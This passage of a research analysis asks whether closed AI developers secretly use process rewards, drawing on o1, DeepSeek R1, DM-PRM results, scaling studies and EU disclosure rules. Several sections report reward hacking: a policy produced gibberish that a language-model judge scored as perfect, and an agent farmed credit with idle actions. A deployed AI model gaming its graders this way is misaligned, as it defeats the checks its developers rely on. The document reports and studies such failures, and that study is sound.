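5. So they probably use process rewards without disclosing it.

The argument doesn't specify a kind of process reward, and it works much better for some kinds than for others.

### Early research on step scores

OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and DeepMind had compared process and outcome feedback the year before. Google DeepMind later used the *Math-Shepherd* method to train PRMs for its PaLM 2 models, according to a passage quoted in *o1's successful marriage* (2024). Both companies therefore knew how to build PRMs before they released reasoning models.

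Given this history, closed developers probably tried PRMs in reinforcement learning, but it is much less certain that they kept them. DeepSeek, which employed several of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers, tried PRMs for R1 and dropped them. The early results were not especially encouraging either, since OpenAI's experiments did not include reinforcement learning and DeepMind's step labels brought no advantage in expert iteration.

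A company with a good PRM could also keep it out of the reward and use it to filter data, as Meta did for Llama 3, or to rank answers. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper that introduced PURE, says process rewards have "unique benefits" for ranking.

### Weak signals on long tasks

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that learning from final rewards is "sucking supervision through a straw", because even a long attempt yields only a single number.

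The amount of information in that number is easy to calculate. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the probability of success is 0.5, 0.61 bits when it is 0.15, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. These amounts don't depend on the length of the attempt, so the information per token falls as tasks get longer, and falls further if success becomes rarer.

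Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made a related point about delayed feedback in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* the following month. He said that a model trained on final scores learns nothing until it has proposed a solution, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If the model could recognise after a thousand steps that an approach was failing, training could immediately discourage it from trying that approach.

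However, a weak signal can be enough if the developer collects a lot of it. Sutskever said that anything that can be done with a value function (a critic) can also be done without one, "just more slowly". Instead of paying for judgements of steps, a developer could pay for more attempts.

The recent progress of coding agents also suggests that final rewards can achieve a lot. In April 2026, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy described a coding agent that can work for an hour restructuring an entire code base. He attributed this progress partly to rewards that a program can verify, such as those from unit tests, and partly to the commercial value of the work. The case for process rewards is therefore stronger for long tasks without such tests, like writing a research report.

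### Whether money can make step scores reliable

Closed developers can buy more expert judgement than academic researchers. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) write in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AI companies recruit people with doctorates to write difficult questions and rubrics for language-model judges. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a medical evaluation. Patel and AJ also report that OpenAI used a judge with a rubric on some of the tasks used to train Deep Research, its research agent.

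Academic failures with process rewards are weak evidence about what closed developers can do. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), researchers divided reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags, and scored the steps with language-model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods worked on any of the three model sizes or two datasets. The researchers wanted a general method, but even the plausible signals were specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra. A large company could afford to build a separate scorer for each kind of task.

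Karpathy's objection is harder to overcome by spending money. He described a training run in which a language model judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings such as "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks because its training data had included nothing like them. A developer can add such strings to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses. He thinks training against a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

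The judge in that story read whole solutions, so the problem applies to learned graders in general, not just those that score steps. Karpathy's example shows that a judge that stays the same while the policy changes gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's o1, wrongly claims that a general language model acting as judge is not vulnerable in this way because the judge does not depend on the policy.

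But his estimate of 10 or 20 steps is too pessimistic as a general rule. DeepSeek trained R1 with preference reward models for 400 steps, and Moonshot used a critic with rubrics to train Kimi K2. More labels and better judges can delay the point at which a policy finds a weakness. Closed developers may know whether they can delay it enough for step scores to be useful in a very long training run, but outsiders do not.

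### What secrecy can explain

Closed developers do protect their methods. When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the full chain of thought from users. Lambert reported in his Interconnects newsletter post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the company was sending warnings to people who tried to extract the chain of thought. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* that most suppliers of training environments serve AI companies under exclusive contracts.

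A company's silence about process rewards is only weak evidence that it uses them. Companies that use process rewards and companies that use only outcome rewards would have much the same reason for secrecy, since it is valuable to know what a rival has abandoned as well as what it uses. Suppose that 95% of companies using process rewards would say nothing about them, as would 90% of companies not using them. Silence would then multiply the odds of use by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, raising an initial estimate of 50% to only about 51%.

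OpenAI has said that it does not penalize its models' reasoning, and its guidelines call for hiding that reasoning from automated graders. Secretly scoring the reasoning with a PRM would contradict this public position, but rewarding sensible tool calls would not. The argument for hidden use is therefore more plausible for an agent's actions than for its reasoning.

### The dispute over o1

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning but did not say what the model was rewarded for. Outsiders looked for clues in the company's published research.

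Lambert proposed in his launch post that OpenAI had combined step scores, like those in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a check of the final answer and probably a length penalty. The following month, *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) similarly hypothesized that PPO rewarded each reasoning step according to how well it contributed to the solution. *Scaling of Search and Learning* called a PRM "more likely" than an outcome reward model for mathematics and code because the solutions involve long chains of reasoning, but presented this as speculation.

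Lambert made the opposite case on 4 December 2024, several weeks before DeepSeek released R1. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he tried to explain o1 without step rewards or search at run time, and found that most of the same evidence fitted this explanation.

| Evidence | Lambert's reading in September | His reading in December |
|---|---|---|
| A graph of accuracy rising with the compute used to answer | OpenAI can vary how many candidate steps o1 generates and scores | OpenAI could have sampled many answers, grouped them by length and scored each group |
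| Reasoning that questions itself and changes direction | A sign of search over possible steps | A habit that training on outcomes can produce |
| OpenAI's description of o1 as one model | One model that both writes and scores steps | One model writing a single long chain of thought |

He had some direct evidence for the second row. When his team trained Tülu 3, an open model, on outcome rewards for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that".

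Even in this version, OpenAI probably judged some of the steps. Lambert supposed that when an attempt ended in a wrong answer, a language model would find where the reasoning went wrong and write a better continuation. He also thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, but did not expect it to use them at scale. In both cases, the judgements would have shaped the training data, but the final reward would still have depended on the answer.

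*o1 a technical primer* drew on the pattern of o1's improvements, which were large where answers could be checked and negligible in more subjective work such as creative writing. One would expect this pattern from verifiable rewards. But the primer points out that a developer could use automated checks to train a PRM, then train the policy on the PRM's scores. That would probably produce the same pattern.

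DeepSeek released R1, which it trained without a process reward model, in January 2025. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 outscored o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, R1 solved 65.9% of problems and o1 solved 63.4%.

DeepSeek-R1 reached reasoning scores similar to o1's without a PRM, so o1's performance doesn't prove that OpenAI used one. But R1's results don't show how OpenAI trained o1. A PRM might have saved OpenAI some computation or helped it get started before anyone knew that outcome rewards would be enough.

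There is also a theoretical reason why comparing the finished models cannot settle the question. *Scaling of Search and Learning* suggests that OpenAI could have turned outcome rewards into step rewards through potential-based shaping, which changes the reward to

shaped reward = r + γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

where φ is any function that assigns a value to each point in a solution. If φ is the probability of success, the added term rewards progress. Shaping leaves the best possible policy unchanged and affects only how training gets there. Real training never quite reaches the best policy, but two models could still behave very similarly after one had received thousands of step rewards and the other none.

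The comparison is harder to interpret if DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the US government's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of this, though Fortune (2025) notes that he gave no details. If OpenAI had used process rewards and DeepSeek had copied its models' outputs, R1 could have inherited some of the benefit. However, o1's full reasoning was hidden, which would have limited what DeepSeek could copy. R1-Zero also improved greatly during training with rule-based rewards alone. Earlier copying could have made that improvement easier but would not explain it by itself.

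*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook from June 2026, still repeats the inference that OpenAI uses process reward models. It cites PRM800K and o1's system card, but acknowledges that OpenAI has not disclosed its training recipe. This adds no new evidence, because neither source describes what o1 was rewarded for during training.

### Remarks by former staff

Karpathy's interview contains the most direct remarks about current practice. Asked why process supervision had not succeeded, he said that there is no obvious way to give partial credit automatically, and that "lots of labs" were trying to do it with language-model judges. This is evidence that companies were working on the problem in 2025, but not that they had solved it or that process rewards were standard.

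His experience at OpenAI makes him a better witness than most outsiders, but he had left more than a year earlier and did not claim inside knowledge. Some papers propose better ways for models to review their own work, but he said he had not seen anyone convincingly show that these work at the scale of a leading company. He added that the companies are fairly closed, "so who knows what they're doing now".

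Sutskever was closer to the relevant research. He co-authored *Let's Verify Step by Step* and was chief scientist at OpenAI until 2024, the year it released o1 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In that interview, he described training that scores only the finished solution and applies that score to every action. He said o1 and R1 are "ostensibly" trained this way.

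If he knew how OpenAI trained o1, this would be the best available evidence that the company used outcome rewards. But "ostensibly" suggests he was repeating the public account, and he may not have been free to say more. For other claims about the industry, he relied on what he had heard or Twitter posts.

He also said that value functions did not have a very prominent role at the time, and that he expected companies to use them in the future, "if not already". Using them would not show that a company uses process rewards, because a value function only redistributes the final reward.

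Dylan Patel and AJ seem to disagree with him about current practice. They expect closed developers to keep using variants of PPO, which normally has a critic, and write that OpenAI's internal version is now materially different from the public one. The two accounts may be compatible, because a critic that only supplies a baseline plays a fairly minor role. But the analysts do not explain how the internal version differs, so their claim is not evidence of step-level rewards.

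### Purchases, job advertisements and patents

Companies' purchases are more concrete evidence than what people say about them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 businesses selling environments for reinforcement learning. Some build copies of popular websites, for about $20,000 each, where an agent can practise shopping or ordering food. The analysts report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, which would cost several million dollars, to train ChatGPT Agent. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers.

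An environment usually includes a way to score the agent, and the analysts mostly describe scoring by results, with success criteria for each task that return a reward. For coding, they expect companies to follow a method like that of SWE-rebench, a public dataset built from changes to real software projects. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and no other test breaks. Of 450,000 proposed changes, 21,336 (about 5%) met all its requirements. If companies do filter tasks this strictly to get reliable tests, final outcomes are probably an important part of their rewards.

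Other purchases could support process rewards. Contractors write rubrics, which may include criteria for individual steps, and some contractors grade models' outputs and give feedback on errors. The environments also record every tool call and its result, so a company would have the data to score an agent's actions. The analysts say these records go into later stages of training, but this could mean that models are trained to imitate good trajectories rather than rewarded for individual steps.

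Scale advertises rubrics that provide both process and outcome rewards, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google buy step-level criteria in 2026. According to Kourabi and Patel, several AI companies mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta's deal with it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were asking for. The analysts present many of their claims about purchases as their own beliefs, without naming sources, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one figure.

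Job advertisements and patents could add only a little to this. An advertisement for a researcher in process supervision would show that a company wants to work on it, which is already fairly clear from Karpathy's remarks. A patent would show that a company had developed a method and thought it worth protecting, but companies patent many things they never use. Applications also normally stay unpublished for 18 months, a long time in this field. The absence of a patent would be even less informative. A company that wants to hide its reward design has good reason not to apply, because a patent has to explain the invention and the company would struggle to detect a rival using the same design.

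### What developers must tell the European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has a way to find out whether a closed developer uses process rewards. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation on it and give this to the office on request.

Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to cover the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward, so accurate documentation should at least describe the kinds of reward involved. But the annex does not mention rewards or process supervision by name. A developer might consider it sufficient to write that it used "reinforcement learning with automated graders". The AI Office would then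 have to ask what the graders read and whether they scored individual steps.

Very little of this has to become public. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, which covers data rather than methods. Businesses that build on a model are entitled to separate documentation, but it is meant to help them understand the model's capabilities and limits and integrate it into their products. The Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive, and a reward design could well qualify as one.

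These duties began in August 2025, and models already on the market by then, such as o1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could therefore learn whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rewards individual steps, but it would probably have to keep the answer confidential.

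## Why published research may not match industrial practice

Academic papers are an imperfect substitute for developers' own accounts because the same methods may not work in both settings. Most published experiments on process rewards use small models and short tasks, and researchers mainly publish the methods that succeeded. Some of these differences make process rewards look more useful than they would be in a production pipeline, while others may make them look less useful.

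### A gain of more than twenty points

PRMs brought gains of only a few percentage points in most of the mathematics experiments. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, report much larger gains for a small agent. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For every step of an attempt, they ask it whether the step made progress on the task. They then add a credit to the step's usual advantage:

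advantage = usual advantage + w · (p − mean of p) / standard deviation of p

where p is the probability for that step, w is a weight, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the steps of all the attempts at the task.

If the mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.2, and w = 1, picking up a potato the task requires (p = 0.55) gets a credit of +2, and looking around the room again (p = 0.05) gets −0.5. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO provides almost no learning signal, but these credits still separate useful steps from idle ones.

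Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They compared DM-PRM with GRPO and GiGPO. GiGPO finds states that several attempts share and compares the results that followed each action taken there, so it gives steps different credit without judging the steps themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

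| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM | GiGPO | GiGPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 66.3 | 90.0 | 86.3 | 91.3 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.5 |
| WebShop | 59.1 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 69.6 |

On household chores in familiar rooms, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised the score by 23.7 points, but GiGPO gained 20 points over GRPO using only outcome rewards. Much of the improvement was therefore available without a process reward. However, GiGPO may work less well in production because it compares actions taken from identical states. Two attempts to repair a large program seldom pass through the same state, as attempts at a chore often do, so GRPO may be the fairer baseline for program repair.

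An earlier paper, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), reports that models with 3 billion parameters trained on process rewards beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld. This is a low bar, because GRPO alone brought Fan's smaller model to 66.3%, while GPT-4o completed 48.0% of tasks, a figure Fan and colleagues take from another paper.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

Each DM-PRM run on ALFWorld took 25 to 60 hours on one GPU. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, more than 1,600 times the longest DM-PRM run. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute between o1 and o3.

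Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how different training methods scale. They fitted the success rate R after an amount of compute C to a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is.

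A method can improve faster at first and still have a lower ceiling. In an invented example, two methods start at 20%, and B is 1 for both. A process reward has a ceiling of 55% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. An outcome reward has a ceiling of 65% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the process reward leads by 37.5% to 29%. The outcome reward overtakes it at 9,500 GPU-hours and leads by 63% to 55% after 100,000. A researcher with only 1,000 GPU-hours would recommend the process reward, even though the outcome reward would be better for a developer with 100,000.

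Khatri and colleagues found reversals of this kind. Small batches did better early in training, but larger ones overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final performance. They did not test process rewards, which they suggest as future work, so their study doesn't show whether process rewards would lose their lead in the same way.

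DM-PRM's results suggest that its advantage may shrink with longer training. In a single run after 60 iterations, GRPO with DM-PRM led plain GRPO by 35 points in familiar rooms. After 150 iterations, the lead averaged 23.7 points across three runs. On WebShop, DM-PRM reached GRPO's final success rate in half the training. These results fit the idea that step credit mainly makes learning faster. However, a model that already completes 90% of its tasks has little room to extend its lead, so the narrowing could also come from the test's upper limit.

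Faster learning would still save a large developer a lot of money, for example by halving a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Even with more compute, a process reward is worth using unless it lowers the best performance the model can reach, or its costs and the risk of reward hacking outweigh the time it saves.

Khatri and colleagues also found that moderately small runs can predict large ones. For stable methods, a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results at 16,000. But they excluded roughly the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits unreliable. This cutoff may not apply to DM-PRM, since Khatri and colleagues trained larger models than Fan and used different tasks, but a 60-hour run is probably far too short for such a forecast. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the need for large experiments sidelines most academic researchers.

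MiniMax had a similar problem with model architecture. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes an attention mechanism that uses less compute than the standard one and seemed to match it on common benchmarks. At a larger scale, models that used it were clearly worse at reasoning that takes several connected steps. MiniMax built tests to detect the weakness in smaller models but warns that such tests may not predict performance at larger scales.

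### Short tasks and long ones

Production tasks are also much longer than most academic ones. For example, *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to use websites but limited each training attempt to 20 steps.

| Source | Policy, in parameters | Longest attempts in training |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | 20 steps |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 50 steps |
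| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | 229.9 billion, with 9.8 billion active per token | 192,000 tokens, with thousands of actions |

Academic experiments with short tasks may underestimate how much process rewards help, since judging each step reliably should help more when a single final score has to cover thousands of actions.

But long tasks also make steps harder to judge. DM-PRM sends the decision model the log of the whole attempt with every request, and each request can hold 24 questions. A 50-step attempt takes three requests, while a 2,000-step attempt would take 84, each with a log about 40 times as long. The decision model would therefore read about 1,120 times as much text for 40 times as many steps. A developer could shorten the log, but the decision model might then miss the earlier event that made a step useful or redundant.

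DM-PRM also needed adjusting for each environment. On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so the decision model gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and returns to the search page 0.47. Comparing each step with the average of all steps taught the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases.

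In one published study, the researchers had two environments to check for problems. MiniMax tested its training system with hundreds of agent designs and thousands of tool-call formats. Checking every combination would take a great deal of work, whereas a penalty for malformed calls needs little adjustment. This may be one reason why the process reward MiniMax describes targets general behaviour such as formatting.

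Academic researchers sometimes use process rewards to avoid costs that large companies can afford. In a paper by He and colleagues, a process reward model graded proposed clicks that were not carried out, partly because running live browsers during training was too slow and expensive. A company that has bought hundreds of simulated websites has less need for this shortcut.

In one experiment, the untrained agent completed 27.5% of tasks. Training it with a simple rule that rewarded actions matching those in successful attempts raised this to 34.7%. Training it with a PRM instead did slightly better, reaching 36.6% or 36.8% depending on the PRM. The experiment had no comparison with ordinary outcome rewards.

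### What gets published, and when

Some research on process rewards comes from companies. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained agents at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. They argue that most industrial data has no answer that a program can check. They instead reward an agent when a language model judges that its tool calls gathered everything it needed, and they penalize repeated or faulty calls.

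People labeled 925 attempts as correct or not. A language model's judgments matched these labels 74.6% of the time when it assessed the tool calls, and 65.3% when it assessed the final answer. On a public set of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with the tool-use reward answered 51.6% correctly, compared with 45.2% for one rewarded for its final answers. The first agent also used a separate model to write its answers, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.

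*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models for agents that analyse data. Several of the researchers work at Zhejiang University and some at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Papers like this one are evidence that companies see a use for process rewards, but company researchers often study methods that their employer's released models never use.

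Published results also overrepresent successes. Suppose 40 teams test a process reward that has no real effect, and chance typically moves their results by two points. About one team will see a gain of four points or more, and that team has the best reason to write a paper. This selection could explain some of the small published gains, but not DM-PRM's gain over GRPO on ALFWorld, which was large in each of three pairs of runs.

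Companies have little reason to publish failures, because doing so saves their rivals from repeating them. DeepSeek's account of its failed experiments with process reward models is unusual. The lack of similar accounts from other developers doesn't mean their experiments succeeded.

Delay explains less of the gap than selective publication does, at least for developers that publish their methods. DeepSeek described R1's training in the month it released the model. MiniMax mentioned its process reward when it launched M2.5 in February 2026 and published the formula in May. A delay of a few months could hide what a developer did for its newest model, but not a practice that had been standard for years. Closed developers may never publish a report. By November 2026, more than two years after previewing o1, OpenAI had not said what it had rewarded the model for.

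Academic work can lag behind industry too. Fan and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, but the policy they trained dates from 2024.

### The precedent of verifiable rewards

OpenAI's o1 is the usual example of industry being ahead of published research. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that verifiable rewards could produce strong reasoning at a large scale. If o1 also relied on verifiable rewards, OpenAI was ahead by about four months, plus the time it took to develop o1.

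Researchers were already training models by checking their answers before o1, so OpenAI's advantage would have been knowing how far the method could go with enough compute, which small academic experiments cannot show.

The example only weakly supports the idea that companies secretly use process rewards, because the advantage was short-lived. DeepMind published its comparison of process and outcome feedback in 2022, so open developers would have to have missed a decisive way of using step scores for much longer, even though several of them have the expertise and compute to look for it.

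### When research is ahead of practice

Researchers may also be developing methods that companies have not yet adopted. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues wrote that outcome reward models still largely dominated conventional alignment, although their survey covers dozens of process-based methods.

New methods take time to reach released models. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* and used it to train R1 about a year later, and other companies then adopted it. By that standard, it is too early to expect DM-PRM in a production pipeline. But PRMs trained on step labels have been available since 2022, so this delay does not explain why most published pipelines don't use them.

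Developers may have tried process rewards and stopped, as DeepSeek did. A developer may also use secondary rewards for only part of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, so a report that describes the final reward could omit them.

Developers may also avoid process rewards because a bad one can produce worse results than having none. Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave credit to any valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned credit but did not advance the task. After 60 iterations it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are very large.

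A failure like this wastes a few days on one GPU for an academic team, but it could waste tens of thousands of GPU-hours in a run the size of R1-Zero's. A developer that already has reliable outcome checks might therefore reasonably prefer them even if it expected a process reward to do slightly better on average. DM-PRM also depends on an outside service, and training stops if that service stays unavailable, which is a minor inconvenience with one GPU but expensive with thousands.

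### Telling a delay from a rejection

Silence is compatible with all of these explanations, but they lead to different expectations about what developers will publish and buy.

| Evidence | Used but not yet published | Tried and dropped | Not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reports on existing models | Describe step rewards | Describe failed trials, or a complete reward without step scores | Describe a complete reward without step scores |
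| Successive models from one developer | Keep step rewards | Remove step rewards | Add them after research shows gains at scale |
| Purchases of step-level criteria | Continue for years | Stop after a trial | Begin later |

Reports on successive models would be the most informative, because a developer that keeps a reward through several generations probably finds it useful. A full account of MiniMax M3's training would be a good test, since MiniMax used a process reward for M2.5 and has not said whether it kept that reward for M3. Purchases of step-level criteria are harder to interpret, because companies may use them only to filter data.

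A public experiment could also settle whether rejecting process rewards makes sense at scale. Khatri and colleagues ran many of their comparisons for 16,000 GPU-hours. Two runs of that size on long agent tasks, one with step rewards and one without, would take 32,000 GPU-hours, about a third of what R1-Zero's training used. If step rewards raised the level at which performance plateaus, developers who left them out would be losing performance. If the two runs converged in performance after a few thousand GPU-hours, a large developer would lose very little by leaving step rewards out.
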